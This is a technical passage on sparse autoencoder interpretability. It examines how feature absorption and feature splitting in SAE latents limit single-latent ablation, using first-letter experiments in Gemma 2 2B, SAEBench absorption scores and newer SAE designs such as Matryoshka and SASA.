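In the toy model without absorption, the child latent is inactive whenever the parent latent is. The value is then always (0 − average)/average = −1, so the condition holds only if the cosine is exactly 1, meaning that both latents write the same direction. A parent and child latent that fire as their labels suggest therefore cannot be an optimum, whatever their directions are. With full absorption, the child latent fires on some inputs where the parent latent is inactive, which widens the range to between −1 and 19. The cosine is now 0.71, and −0.71 lies within this range,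 so the condition holds.

The same condition applies to partial absorption. With fixed magnitudes, any δ below 1 fails it because the parent latent still fires whenever the child does. With varying magnitudes, the parent latent is silent on some inputs that contain the child, which is enough to widen the range (see the last row of the table above).

Dorrell concludes that absorption is a form of splitting. Both replace a general and a specific category with categories that exclude each other, and in absorption one of these is "everything not covered by a more specific latent". The theory also predicts that splitting continues as SAEs get wider, until each direction in the data has its own latent.

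The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and real SAEs do have encoders. Still, an SAE trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small had no violations on its training text among about 14 million pairs of latents. Dorrell did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, mostly in pairs where one latent fired only if the other did. The exceptions an SAE learns therefore seem to suit its training text. A researcher who ablates a general latent on very different text may find it firing alongside the specific ones.

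Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain absorption without relying on the saving in sparsity. They analyse only the reconstruction loss, assume features are so rare that they hardly ever occur together, and look for partial minima, where adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss. Training can get stuck at such a point even if a better solution exists.

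Their example is an SAE in which one latent fires on every breed of dog. They prove that if such a latent is possible, then so is an arrangement in which one breed, say the Border Collie, has its own latent and the general latent fires only on the other breeds. Such arrangements are linked to partial minima, and training could stop at one. If this happens in practice, weakening the sparsity penalty would not remove absorption entirely. But the theorem doesn't show that training stops there more often than elsewhere, whereas the sparsity argument gives a reason for absorption to be favoured.

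### Absorption as a shared direction

Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" to mean that one shared direction replaces the children's own directions, and they derive when the training objective favors this. In their model, each child has the direction v + αr_i, where v is common to the family (such as "fruit"), r_i is specific to the child (such as "apple"), and α sets how distinctive the children are. The vectors v and r_i are all orthogonal and have length 1. If k children are present, the input is kv plus α times the sum of their specific directions.

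The SAE pays a price λ for each active latent, plus the squared reconstruction error. It can represent the input in two ways:

- With one latent for each child, reconstruction is perfect and the cost is λk.
- With a single latent for v, the specific directions are lost. The error is α²k and the total cost is α²k + λ.

The single latent is at least as cheap when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For α² = 0.25, the boundary is 0.5 with two children present and about 0.33 with four. With one child present there is no boundary, because the loss is α² + λ with the single shared latent and only λ with the child's own latent. The "short" case has one child present, since a token is only one word, so the formula does not predict an exception there.

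The two senses of "absorption" have opposite consequences for ablation. If one latent carries v for the whole family, ablating it removes "fruit" everywhere, and what distinguishes apples from pears stays in the SAE error term. If each child has its own latent, each of those latents also writes v, so a researcher has to ablate all k active latents to remove "fruit". Zhang and colleagues treat this second case as the alternative to absorption, but it is an extreme case of what Chanin and colleagues call absorption, in which no general latent remains.

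In 30 synthetic settings, the predicted boundary was within about 5% of the observed one. This is the strongest evidence for the boundary but also the least surprising, because the check computed the loss of each strategy directly, without training an SAE. When the researchers trained TopK SAEs, 12 of 16 settings matched to within one step of the sparsity budget. In the other four, the SAEs kept a general latent together with specific ones.

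The preregistered test on a language model failed. It required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted boundary and measured absorption across 50 families of nouns in Pythia-160m, but the correlation was +0.41. The researchers attributed this mainly to family size, which affected both quantities, and developed a new measure based on decoder directions. On held-out families, it gave correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11, controlling for family size. Because they chose the measure after the failure, with a different version for each layer, the only independent support comes from the held-out families, all tested in one small model.

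Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem does not predict that a latent will skip part of its concept, and they attribute this skipping to training with an L1 penalty. The BatchTopK experiment contradicts this explanation, because Chanin and colleagues found skipping there without an L1 penalty.

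## All 26 letters: how often the main latent misses

If absorption lowers the training loss wherever a specific concept implies a general one, real SAEs should contain many exceptions like "short". Chanin and colleagues looked for them across the alphabet in Gemma 2 2B, using the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 65,536 latents (16k and 65k). As with S, they chose each letter's main latent by its cosine similarity with the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out clearly, but in every SAE the main latents classified first letters worse than the probes did.

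At a low L0, the main latents have high precision but low recall, so ablating one leaves many words that start with its letter unchanged. At a high L0, they have high recall but low precision, so the ablation also changes words that don't start with the letter.

### Replacing one letter with another

If the model uses the main latents to name the first letter, editing them should change its answer. Suppose the word is "lamp" and the new letter, chosen at random, is R. The researchers then

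1. encode the activation vector at "lamp" with the SAE,
2. set the main latent for L to zero,
3. set the main latent for R to its average activation on tokens that start with R, and
4. run the rest of the model and compare the probabilities of L and R with their original values.

The test covered layers 0 to 9. The edits worked better with the 16k SAEs than with the 65k ones, and best at an L0 between 75 and 150. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, the edits substantially replaced the old letter with the new one, though success varied with both letters.

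Chanin and colleagues warn that these averages hide the difference noted earlier between tokens that the edit changed completely and tokens that it did not affect.

Absorption would produce this pattern. On "short", zeroing latent 6510 removes nothing, so after the edit the activation contains both the S direction from latent 1085 and the direction of the new letter, and the result could be either letter. But the test makes two changes at once, so the edit can also fail because the new letter's average activation is too weak for that word. Running step 2 without step 3 would show how often the old letter remains after ablation.

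The researchers connect the success of an edit with the F1 of the main latents, which was also higher in the narrower SAEs. The two don't match closely, because in the first 13 layers F1 peaks at an L0 of about 25 to 50, well below the best range for editing. Recall probably explains the difference, since it rises with L0 and an edit can only remove a latent that is active. Low precision does no harm in this test because every word in it starts with the letter under study.

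### The absorption rate

The replacement test doesn't identify what carries the letter on the words that resist. For that, Chanin and colleagues defined the absorption rate, which they compute for each letter and SAE as follows:

1. Find the main latents with a k-sparse probe, adding another latent as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the missed tokens, on which the linear probe is right about the letter but every main latent is inactive. If there are more than 200, pick 200 at random.
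3. On each missed token, estimate the effect of ablating each active latent, using integrated gradients and the same metric m as for "short".
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest negative effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is larger than the next one by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens with this letter that the linear probe classifies correctly.

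Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 tokens that start with S, and the main latents fire on 700 of them. The researchers test 200 of the 300 missed tokens and find 60 absorbed, which suggests 90 among all 300. The absorption rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%, although the main latents miss 30% of the tokens. Ablating the main latents would have no effect on any of the 300.

Step 1 keeps ordinary splitting out of the count. If an SAE has one latent for words with a capital S and another for words with a small s, both count as main latents, so neither group of words counts as an exception.

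The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting the data and report that they work about equally well from 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 increase and from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead over the next latent. Latent 1085 passes easily. The cosine threshold is much less selective. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions have a cosine above 0.025 about one time in nine, so an unrelated latent could pass by chance. Chanin and colleagues use this threshold mainly to avoid running ablations on latents that are clearly unrelated to the letter.

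The rate was also computed without the projection control from the "short" experiment, so it may be too high because it includes latents whose ablation matters only by removing the model's information about which word it is reading.

The rate rose as SAEs became wider and as their L0 fell. This fits the explanation from training, since a wider SAE has more latents available for specific words and a sparser one gains more from using one latent instead of two. The rate differed greatly between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. Chanin and colleagues also recomputed it for layers 0 to 3 with the metric that subtracts the highest wrong logit instead of the mean, and got a curve of almost the same shape with slightly higher rates.

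The researchers stopped at layer 17 because ablations at the word have little effect once the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt. In later layers, the formula would therefore give a rate near zero however much absorption the SAEs contain. They believe absorption continues in those layers, but the test cannot detect it.

They consider the rate an underestimate even in the early layers. Step 2 leaves out partial absorption because it counts a weakly firing main latent as active. Step 4 leaves out absorption by several latents together. If two latents each lower m by 3 on the same word, neither leads the other by 1.0, so the word is not counted, even though ablating both might remove the letter.

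### SAEBench's absorption score

Karvonen and colleagues inspected SAEs by hand and found that in some of them, most cases of absorption were partial, involved several absorbing latents, or both. The ablation test misses these cases, so for SAEBench they replaced the ablation with a measurement of how much each latent writes along the probe direction p.

Let M be the total that the main latents write along p, which is the sum of f_i (d_i · p) over those latents, and let A be the same sum over the absorbing latents. If the probe classifies the token correctly and M is smaller than the activation vector's own component along p, the token's score is

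A / (A + M)

Otherwise the token's score is 0. The SAE's absorption score is the average over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. SAEBench publishes 1 minus this average so that higher is better for all its metrics. For "short", where latent 6510 does not activate, M is 0 and the score is 1. The toy input with partial absorption, where the parent latent supplies 0.22 and the child latent 0.78, scores 0.78.

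This score also works in late layers, takes less compute than an ablation, and doesn't need a prompt that makes the model spell. On one RTX 3090, scoring a 16k SAE takes about 26 minutes, after a 33-minute setup that researchers can reuse for other SAEs.

The drawback is that the score measures only what latents write, not what the later layers use. Chanin and colleagues had described almost the same calculation in an appendix, but kept the ablation because they wanted to show that absorbing latents affect the model's answers.

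SAEBench's default settings also make the definition very broad. An absorbing latent needs only a positive contribution along p, with no minimum cosine, no minimum share of the total, and no limit on how many latents can count. Suppose that on some word the whole activation has a component of 1.0 along p, and the main latents contribute 0.8 of it. Twenty unrelated latents overlap slightly with p and contribute 0.02 each, and a few others contribute −0.2 in total. A is then 0.4, and the score is 0.4 / 1.2, or 33%, although no latent has taken over representing the letter. If the main latents contributed 1.0, the score would be 0 even with the same small overlaps.

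Other papers use stricter rules, such as the 40% minimum for full absorption in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Absorption scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same thresholds, and changing the thresholds can reverse a result.

Karvonen and colleagues found that ReLU SAEs, the basic design with a penalty on activation, had the worst absorption scores among the seven designs they trained. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* applied the same 40% rule to 36 of the SAEBench SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, half of them ReLU and half TopK. Averaged over the 26 letters, absorption never exceeded 7.8% in the ReLU SAEs, while the 65k TopK SAEs reached 22 to 32% at an L0 of 20 to 40. The results probably differ because very sparse ReLU SAEs often have no good main latent for a letter and no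 single replacement. The latents closest to the probe fired on only 9 to 70% of the letter's tokens, and no other latent took over the rest. This would count as absorption under a score that adds up small contributions, but not under a rule that requires one dominant latent.

### How many latents carry a letter

The same study gives the best available estimate of how large a "starts with S" group would have to be. The researchers used the 168,964 tokens in Gemma 2 2B's vocabulary that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space, and put each one after two lines of solved spelling examples. They chose the main latents on 80% of the tokens and took their measurements on the remaining 20%. They started with the latent closest to the probe and added up to ten more, each only if it raised F1 by more than 0.03.

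The table shows some of the SAEs. Precision and F1 are for the single latent closest to the probe, averaged over letters. The last column is the share of correctly classified tokens that a different latent has absorbed. This share is pooled over all letters, so common letters count for more.

| SAE | Precision | F1 | Absorbed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4k latents, L0 of 40 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 4% |
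| TopK, 65k latents, L0 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 41% |
| TopK, 65k latents, L0 of 160 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 3% |
| TopK, 65k latents, L0 of 640 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0% |
| ReLU, 65k latents, L0 of 187 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 12% |

In the 65k TopK SAE with an L0 of 40, the main latent for a typical letter has a precision of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.39, which implies a recall of about 26%. Ablating only this latent would leave about three quarters of the letter's tokens unchanged, yet someone checking its activations would find that four in five fit the label.

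Raising L0 almost eliminates absorption, but the latent closest to the probe then no longer represents a single letter. At an L0 of 640, it fires on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. Ablating it would reach more of the S words but would also affect much of the rest of the vocabulary.

In the SAE with 41% absorption, each letter has about 79 absorbing latents, and 26 of them account for half of the absorbed tokens. Most represent words or word stems, often together with translations that share the letter, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". Each absorbs only about 1% of the tokens that the main latents miss.

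These figures allow a rough estimate of how many tokens a joint ablation would cover. In TopK SAEs with 16k or 65k latents and an L0 of at most 80, absorption accounts for 50 to 71% of the missed tokens. If its share is similar here, the main latents miss 58 to 82% of the letter's tokens and fire on the other 18 to 42%. Ablating the 26 most important absorbing latents as well would add about 20 percentage points of coverage. Ablating all 79 would add at most 41, which still leaves roughly a fifth to two fifths of the tokens without any latent known to carry the letter.

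The count of 79 is probably too low. It includes a latent only if it absorbs at least three test tokens, and the test set contains only a fifth of the vocabulary. A latent such as 1085, which fires on the few spellings of one word, would often absorb too few to be counted. The letter S has more tokens than most, so its group is probably larger than average.

In the 4k SAE with the same L0, a much smaller group of latents covers a larger share of the tokens. The main latent for S, number 3477, fires on 77% of the S tokens in the test set and misses 682. Other latents absorb 486 of those, and latent 2108 alone absorbs 306. Ablating 3477 and 2108 together would therefore cover about 87% of the S tokens. The size of the group depends at least as much on the SAE as on the concept, so a main latent with the same label could belong to a group of two in one SAE and a hundred in another.

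Latent 2108 also shows that ablation can remove more than an activation's entire component along a letter's probe. On the token "stal", the latent contributes 2.05 times the activation's component along the S probe, and other parts of the activation cancel the excess. Ablating 2108 there would leave about −1.05 times the original component, so later layers would receive an activation less like an S word's than one with no S component.

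All of these counts are based on latents' contributions along a probe direction. The study did not ablate the 79 latents or any others, although layer 12 is early enough for the test that Chanin and colleagues used.

### Missed tokens that no latent absorbs

Over all 36 SAEs, only 19% of the tokens missed by a letter's main latent were absorbed. For this figure, the main latent is instead the one that fires on the fewest tokens while still covering at least 70% of the letter. The figure is far below the 50 to 71% in the narrower set of TopK SAEs because it also includes the sparse ReLU SAEs that lack a dominant latent for many letters.

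Some tokens, such as Indonesian verbs that begin with "ber" or "me", go unabsorbed because the model represents their first letter weakly. Among the verbs that the probe classified correctly and the main latents missed, other latents absorbed only 1 of 84 "ber" verbs and 6 of 243 "me" verbs. For these words, there may be no set of latents whose ablation removes the letter, because there is little of the letter direction to remove. If the model still names the letter correctly, it probably uses other information, such as the token's identity.

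A researcher can't estimate absorption from recall alone. Across SAEs, the share of a letter's tokens that the main latent missed had a correlation of only 0.15 with the absorption rate. The correlation rose to 0.95 when the count included only missed tokens on which another latent that strongly favours the letter fired. A version of this count that uses only token labels and activations, without a probe, had a correlation of 0.99 with the probe-based rate across the TopK SAEs. It is therefore an easy first check for concepts with a list of known examples.

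### Are absorbing latents children of the main latent?

According to Chanin and colleagues, absorption needs a child feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* disputes this using evidence from 7,067 absorbing latents, found in the 31 SAEs that had any. The paper defines one latent as lying below another if at least 70% of the tokens that activate the first also activate the second. No absorbing latent lay below its main latent, and in 99.99% of cases the main latent did not lie below the absorbing latent either. The paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other.

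This part of the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because absorption removes the overlap that the test relies on. In the toy model at full absorption, the child latent never fires together with the parent latent, even though the child feature occurs only when the parent feature does. The test would therefore place neither latent below the other and fail to detect the parent-child relationship.

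A better test compares the absorbing latent with the letter instead of with the main latent. This comparison gives the study a stronger finding, that about half of the absorbing latents' tokens don't start with the letter. Latent 2108 fires on 4,379 tokens, and only 56% start with S. Most of the others contain "st" later on, as in "estanding", "isStatic" and "RestController". The latent represents the letter sequence "st", which does not imply that a word starts with S. However, the rule of three test tokens leaves out many latents for single words, which are the most likely to be true children, as "short" is of "starts with S".

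Both kinds of absorbing latent therefore seem to exist, but the sparsity argument explains an overlap less easily. Absorption was already much weaker in the toy experiment where the child occurred without the parent only 5% of the time, whereas latent 2108 fires without an initial S on 44% of its tokens. The explanation may partly be that the main latents also often fire on tokens with the letter in second place, so "estanding" may contain some of the same direction.

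The study finds a second mechanism in TopK SAEs, where a latent fires only if it ranks among the K most strongly activated on a token. At K = 20, on tokens where a more specific latent fired and the main latent didn't, the main latent's value before the ranking was positive 85 to 96% of the time, compared with 2 to 12% for a random latent. The main latent would have fired in an SAE without the ranking, but other latents outranked it. It usually ranked far below the cutoff, with a median rank between 500 and 2,900 for K of 80 and above.

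Zero-ablating the absorbing latent leaves every other activation unchanged, so the main latent stays at zero and the letter disappears from the SAE's output. If a researcher instead blocked the absorbing latent before the ranking, one other latent would take its place, but it would rarely be the main latent, whose median rank is 500 or more.

In an ablation test, removing a latent that is a true child of S changes only words that start with S. Removing latent 2108 along with the main latent also changes "RestController", so a group of latents chosen to remove a letter completely will change many words that don't start with it.

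### SAEs trained to absorb less

Because the training objective creates the pressure towards absorption, several groups have changed the objective. The best-known design is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2024. It contains nested smaller SAEs, each using only the first part of the latents, and each is trained to reconstruct the activation on its own. The smallest has too few latents to give each word one, so its general S latent has to fire on "short" for it to reconstruct the activation well. If that latent didn't fire, the reconstruction would be worse, which counteracts the pressure towards absorption.

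In Karvonen and colleagues' comparison of 65k SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores. Absorption worsened in every design as width increased from 4k to 65k latents, but only slightly in the Matryoshka SAEs. The researchers reported a 30 to 40% advantage for hierarchical designs on the metrics that separate designs most clearly, which include absorption. The Matryoshka SAEs had poorer reconstruction than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0. Their advantage applied mainly between an L0 of 40 and 200, and above 200 they were often no better than the rest.

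Later designs try to reduce absorption without worsening reconstruction. Jin and colleagues add their consistency penalty to a BatchTopK SAE and compare it with TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and OrtSAE baselines on SAEBench, with 60 to 120 active latents per token. They report that their SAE has the lowest absorption and splitting among the designs with good reconstruction, but they exclude the Matryoshka SAEs from that group. The exclusion suggests that Matryoshka SAEs still absorbed less but reconstructed less accurately than the SAE with the new penalty.

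*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) freezes a core of encoder rows from earlier SAEs and trains new 65k Matryoshka SAEs around them. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the new SAEs matched or improved on the absorption scores of the comparison SAEs. But less absorption doesn't guarantee latents that are easier to label. In the main version, which exempts the core latents from the limit on active latents, the automated interpretability scores fell sharply at the lowest L0 values.

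*Tree SAE* (2026), another design for hierarchical features, uses the first-letter tests but counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. This sensibly excludes latents unrelated to the letter, but it can also exclude the worst cases of absorption. The average F1 of 0.39 in the 65k TopK SAE described above is below this threshold.

The differences between designs may be less certain than they look. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench by rerunning metrics with new random seeds on the same SAE, comparing scores with the ground truth on synthetic SAEs, and checking whether the metrics could distinguish stages of training. Two metrics failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings. The others were noisier and distinguished SAEs less well than researchers had assumed, and even the most reliable one separated variants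 of the same design poorly.

### Whether one latent is then enough

An SAE can get a better absorption score even if ablating its main latent still doesn't remove the letter. The score counts every latent that passes the F1 step as a main latent, so an SAE that divides S words evenly among five latents, with no exceptions, could have no absorption. A researcher would still have to ablate all five. The score also leaves out the SAE error term, and ablating latents doesn't remove any part of the S direction in that term.

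SAEBench contains two tests based on zero-ablation, Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation. Both remove sets of 5 to 500 latents, so neither tests a single latent. Karvonen and colleagues emphasise sets of 20. Both tests also measure the accuracy of probes on the edited activations instead of the model's own answers. These are the two metrics that Chanin found unreliable.

A small extension of the experiment on "short" would answer the question. For each S word that the model can spell, a researcher would ablate the main latent of a Matryoshka SAE at some layer up to 17, measure the fall in m, and repeat this with a BatchTopK SAE of the same width and L0. Removing the probe direction from the activation would give a reference for how far m can fall on that word. The share of words on which ablating the main latent comes close to this reference would be more useful than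 the average fall.

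## Split latents: upper and lower case L, and "the" in different contexts

Ablating one split latent also leaves part of the behaviour in place. This is less of a problem than absorption, because a narrow label such as "starts with a capital L" can be accurate, and a researcher can then use it to predict which words the ablation will miss.

Bricken and colleagues observed splitting in a one-layer transformer. One latent in a small SAE fired on base64, a way of writing files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. As they widened the SAE from 512 latents to more than 131,000, this latent split into three, which Dorrell lists as digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64.

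The disappearance of the general latent is weak evidence about how the language model represents the concept. Dorrell argues that dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, splits hierarchies even when the network represents them. The model may still use one direction for the general concept, with several latents writing it. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can do well on the usual scores while splitting one feature of the model into several latents.

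### One letter, two latents

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of splitting in the Gemma Scope SAE for layer 0 with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 105. Two latents align with the probe for L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l, such as "la" inside "naplaćuje" and "li" inside the name "Søli". Latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital L, as in "LC, an aluminum boat" and "LIFT and LF-Net".

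The narrow labels depend on the judgment of the person or model that writes them. All the examples for latent 7657 start with a capital L, so the label "starts with L" would fit them too. Someone who chose that label would ablate 7657 on "lamp", find no effect, and might suspect absorption, even though the latent only ever covered capitals.

A k-sparse probe detects the split. In cases like this one, F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1 when the researchers let the probe use a second latent, while for the letter N it stayed roughly constant. Judging by the size of the rise, the second latent probably adds far fewer tokens than the first one covers. For example, if every firing is correct and F1 rises from 0.80 to 0.88, the better latent fires on 67% of the L tokens and the two together fire on 79%. If each latent had covered a different half of the tokens, F1 would have risen from 0.67 to 1.

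Chanin and colleagues report no ablation of 7112 or 7657, but ablating a latent has no effect on tokens where it doesn't fire. Ablating 7112 therefore changes nothing on "London" if only 7657 fires there, and ablating 7657 changes nothing on "lamp" if only 7112 fires there. In the invented figures above, ablating the better latent leaves 33% of the L tokens unchanged, and ablating both leaves 21%. The correct answer in the spelling prompt is the capital letter in either case, so both latents would have to contribute to the logit of "L". After layer 0, the model also has 25 layers left in which it could recompute the letter from the rest of the activation, so even ablating both latents might have less effect than expected.

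Chanin and colleagues don't think this kind of splitting is necessarily a problem, because the split latents are easy to identify and a researcher may prefer separate latents for the two cases. They found more splits per letter in sparser SAEs.

### Different triggers, similar directions

The labels of the two L latents make it obvious that they belong together. Pairs are harder to recognise in what *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) calls feature sharding, where two latents have nearly the same decoder direction but dissimilar encoder rows and separate firing positions. In the paper's invented example, an SAE has several latents that all write the colour direction instead of one latent for colour. Each fires only when some other condition also holds, such as gendered language or a certain position in the sentence. Ablating one removes colour only in that context, and its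 label may mention the context but not colour.

The training objective does little to prevent two latents from sharing a decoder direction while firing on different inputs. If they never fire together, they incur no more sparsity penalty than a single latent, because only one of them is active on any input. If they had the same encoder row instead, they would fire on the same inputs, and the SAE could lower its sparsity penalty by merging them into one latent that writes the sum of their directions. Some training methods also penalise latents that never fire, and under those methods a second latent that has the same decoder direction but fires on different inputs can be an advantage.

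This example uses an SAE with 65,536 latents, 80 active per token, trained on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Latent 41902 fires in contexts with a definite article ("the" or "The"). Latent 46571 fires in possessive contexts, including "whose" and the ending "'s". The cosine similarity between the two latents is 0.21 for their encoder rows and 0.74 for their decoder directions. On 192 short Wikipedia texts, 41902 fired 316 times and 46571 fired 57 times, but they fired together on only 7 tokens.

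To compare what the two latents do to the output, Zhang and Wang added their directions to the model's activations instead of ablating them:

1. They wrote 20 prompts that end just before a noun, such as "The committee's primary" and "Every project needs a clear", and kept the 18 on which neither latent fired at the last token.
2. At that token they added one latent's decoder direction, scaled to 5% of the typical length of the activation vector.
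3. They ran the rest of the model and recorded the change in the logit of " aim" as the next token.
4. They repeated this with the other latent and with two control latents, which fired about as often as the originals but had decoder directions almost perpendicular to theirs.

The logit rose by an average of 0.56 for latent 41902, with increases on 15 of the 18 prompts, and by 0.61 for latent 46571, with increases on 16. On average, it rose 0.47 more for these two latents than for the controls, which implies a rise of about 0.11 for the controls. The two latents' logit changes across the 18 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.943.

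That last figure compares the changes in only one token's logit, and the researchers had picked out that token, " aim", in exploratory work before they fixed the prompts. Some similarity was to be expected, because two directions with a cosine of 0.74 share about 55% of their squared length. The experiment adds the directions where neither latent is active, so it shows that both directions can push the model towards the same word, but not that the model relies on either latent where it fires. Ablating each latent on its own tokens, and then the other latent on those same tokens, would test whether the model relies on them there.

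Zhang and Wang also measured how often such pairs occur. They collected pairs of latents with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 from five families of SAEs and sorted them by where the two latents fire. As controls, they used pairs with a cosine below 0.3 that fired about as often.

| Where the two latents fire | Pairs with similar decoder directions | Control pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Largely separate positions | 21.5% | 80.0% |
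| One latent's positions mostly inside the other's | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| Mostly the same positions | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| Partial overlap | 33.3% | 16.7% |

Two unrelated latents normally fire at separate positions, so the 21.5% is evidence of splitting only when the directions and the contexts also match. When the encoder rows also had to be dissimilar, the share of suitable pairs fell to between 2.6% and 3.8%, depending on L0. For the pairs with separate positions, Zhang and Wang had a language model read the contexts that activated each latent most strongly, without telling it which pairs were controls. It consistently found two subclasses of one parent concept in 15.8% of the pairs, compared with 3.3% of controls. For 51.4% of the pairs, the contexts gave too little evidence for a judgement.

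The pairs that passed are often grammatical splits. In another Pythia-160M SAE, latent 2081 fires on "they" and latent 3844 on "he" and "she". Their decoder cosine is 0.76, and they never fired at the same position in fresh text. A researcher would have to ablate both to remove third-person pronouns.

Zhang and Wang suggest that absorption fits the nested pattern, in which one latent's positions lie inside the other's. But after full absorption the two latents never fire together, so the pair would be classed as having separate positions. Many absorbing latents would not enter the comparison, since latent 1085 has a cosine of only 0.12 with the S direction. So neither the 21.5% nor the 15.3% is an estimate of how common absorption is.

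The pairs of latents that mostly activate on the same tokens are a different problem for ablation. If a researcher zeroes one latent, the other still adds a similar direction at the same token.

Similar directions are also most common among the latents a researcher is likely to look at first. Zhang and Wang ranked each SAE's latents by their average share of the total activation on a token. In the median SAE, the top quarter had 1.64 times as many close matches per latent as the average active latent.

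### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts seem to need more than the single direction that the explanations so far assume. At layer 8 of Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the months form a ring, and so do those for the days of the week. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that an SAE has to split such a concept if too few latents are allowed to fire for it at once.

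For example, suppose the concept's points form a ring of radius t and only one latent can fire for the concept on each input. A latent can only reproduce points along its own direction, so its error for a point at an angle φ from that direction is t · sin φ. To keep the error below 10% of t, the angle must stay under about 5.7 degrees. Covering the whole ring then takes 16 directions if activations can be negative, and 32 if they can't, as in an ordinary SAE. Halving the permitted error roughly doubles the number. If two latents can fire at once, two perpendicular latents are enough to reproduce every point exactly, or four if activations can't be negative.

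The paper proves a general version. For a concept with d dimensions, of which at most k latents may be active at once and k is smaller than d, the number of latents N needed for an error of at most ε satisfies

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. With d = 2 and k = 1 the exponent is 1, as on the ring. With d = 3 and k = 1 it is 2, so halving the error quadruples the bound. Once k reaches d, the pressure to split disappears.

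The theorem assumes that the concept's values fill a continuous patch of its space. This assumption fits age better than months of the year. There are only twelve months, and if each always produced the same vector, twelve latents would be enough at any precision. The bound also depends on how many latents the SAE can use for this one concept, which its overall L0 doesn't determine.

A second argument applies even when enough latents are allowed to fire. At a point on the ring midway between two perpendicular latents, with t = 1, both latents fire at 0.71, for a total activation of 1.41. A third latent pointing directly at that point would reproduce it equally well by firing at 1. An L1 penalty therefore favors the extra latent, much as it favors absorption. The paper proves that adding any such direction lowers the loss if the concept's values are spread evenly over a sphere, the penalty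 is not too strong, and the SAE always finds the best activations. The proof doesn't extend to TopK SAEs, and the researchers state that neither result shows that training a TopK SAE must lead to splitting.

An experiment on synthetic activations suggests that lowering L0 can spread a concept over more latents. The researchers counted how many latents of a TopK SAE supply 90% of its output for each known concept. For concepts with 16 dimensions, lowering L0 from 64 to 32 raised the count from about 32 to about 647 and worsened reconstruction. For concepts with 4 dimensions, the count stayed near 8.

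Researchers selected 77 latents that respond to month names from a published SAE for Mistral-7B. The 12 latents that contribute most to representing the months supply only 28% of the group's combined activation on month names. Ablating those 12 together would leave most of the activation in place, although shares of activation may not match shares of effect.

The proposed remedy, SASA, makes latents fire in groups. The GPT-2 version has 4,096 groups of six latents. For each token, 20 groups are active, and all six latents in an active group may take any value, so a group can represent a whole ring. On families of concepts such as weekdays, colours and countries, SASA had a mean absorption score of 23.9%, compared with 46.4% for the best of three ordinary designs. It reconstructed activations slightly less well, and its groups were a little harder for language models to describe.

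SASA's advantage on concept families comes partly from how the score counts latents. It counts a SASA group of six latents as one unit but each latent of an ordinary SAE separately. When the researchers reduced the group size to two, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the ordinary designs.

They also tested removal in Mistral-7B. They chose the group that best distinguished month names from other text and removed the part of the activation in that group's decoder space. On prompts that call for a month name, the probability that the model would continue with one fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. For weekdays it fell from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing a control group's space left the month probability at 84.7% or higher.

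The drop in probability is large and specific, but about half of the original remains, even though the edit is stronger than zero-ablation because it also removes whatever other groups and the SAE error term have written in that space. Collecting a concept's directions in one group makes them easier to find, but the model can still produce a month in other ways.

### Letters of the next token

The first-letter latents discussed so far concern the token the model is reading. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found others that concern the token the model is about to write. For each latent, they listed the 100 tokens its decoder direction promotes most and the 100 it suppresses most, and kept the latent if at least 90 tokens in either list started with the same character. At layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, 114 latents met this criterion,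 and 21 of them were dense, meaning they fired on more than a tenth of all tokens.

Each letter has several latents, some broad and some narrow. Latent 4664 affects tokens that start with C and fires on 14% of tokens. Latent 14857 affects tokens that start with "cu", such as "cur" and "Cur", and fires on 0.6%. Sun and colleagues attribute this difference in breadth to feature splitting, which may be driven by how often letter sequences occur.

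Splitting in the strict sense replaces the general latent, but here a broad latent for C (4664) remains alongside the narrow one (14857). The pair is an example of absorption if 4664 doesn't fire where 14857 does, but the firing rates alone aren't enough to determine this.

An advantage of ablating these latents is that no later layer can make up for the loss. Zeroing a latent at layer 25 subtracts its contribution directly from the logits, apart from a final rescaling. If both C latents raise the logit of "current" at some position, ablating 4664 alone leaves the contribution of 14857 untouched. Some of the 114 latents suppress their letter, so ablating one of those makes the letter more likely.

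### Where splitting ends and absorption begins

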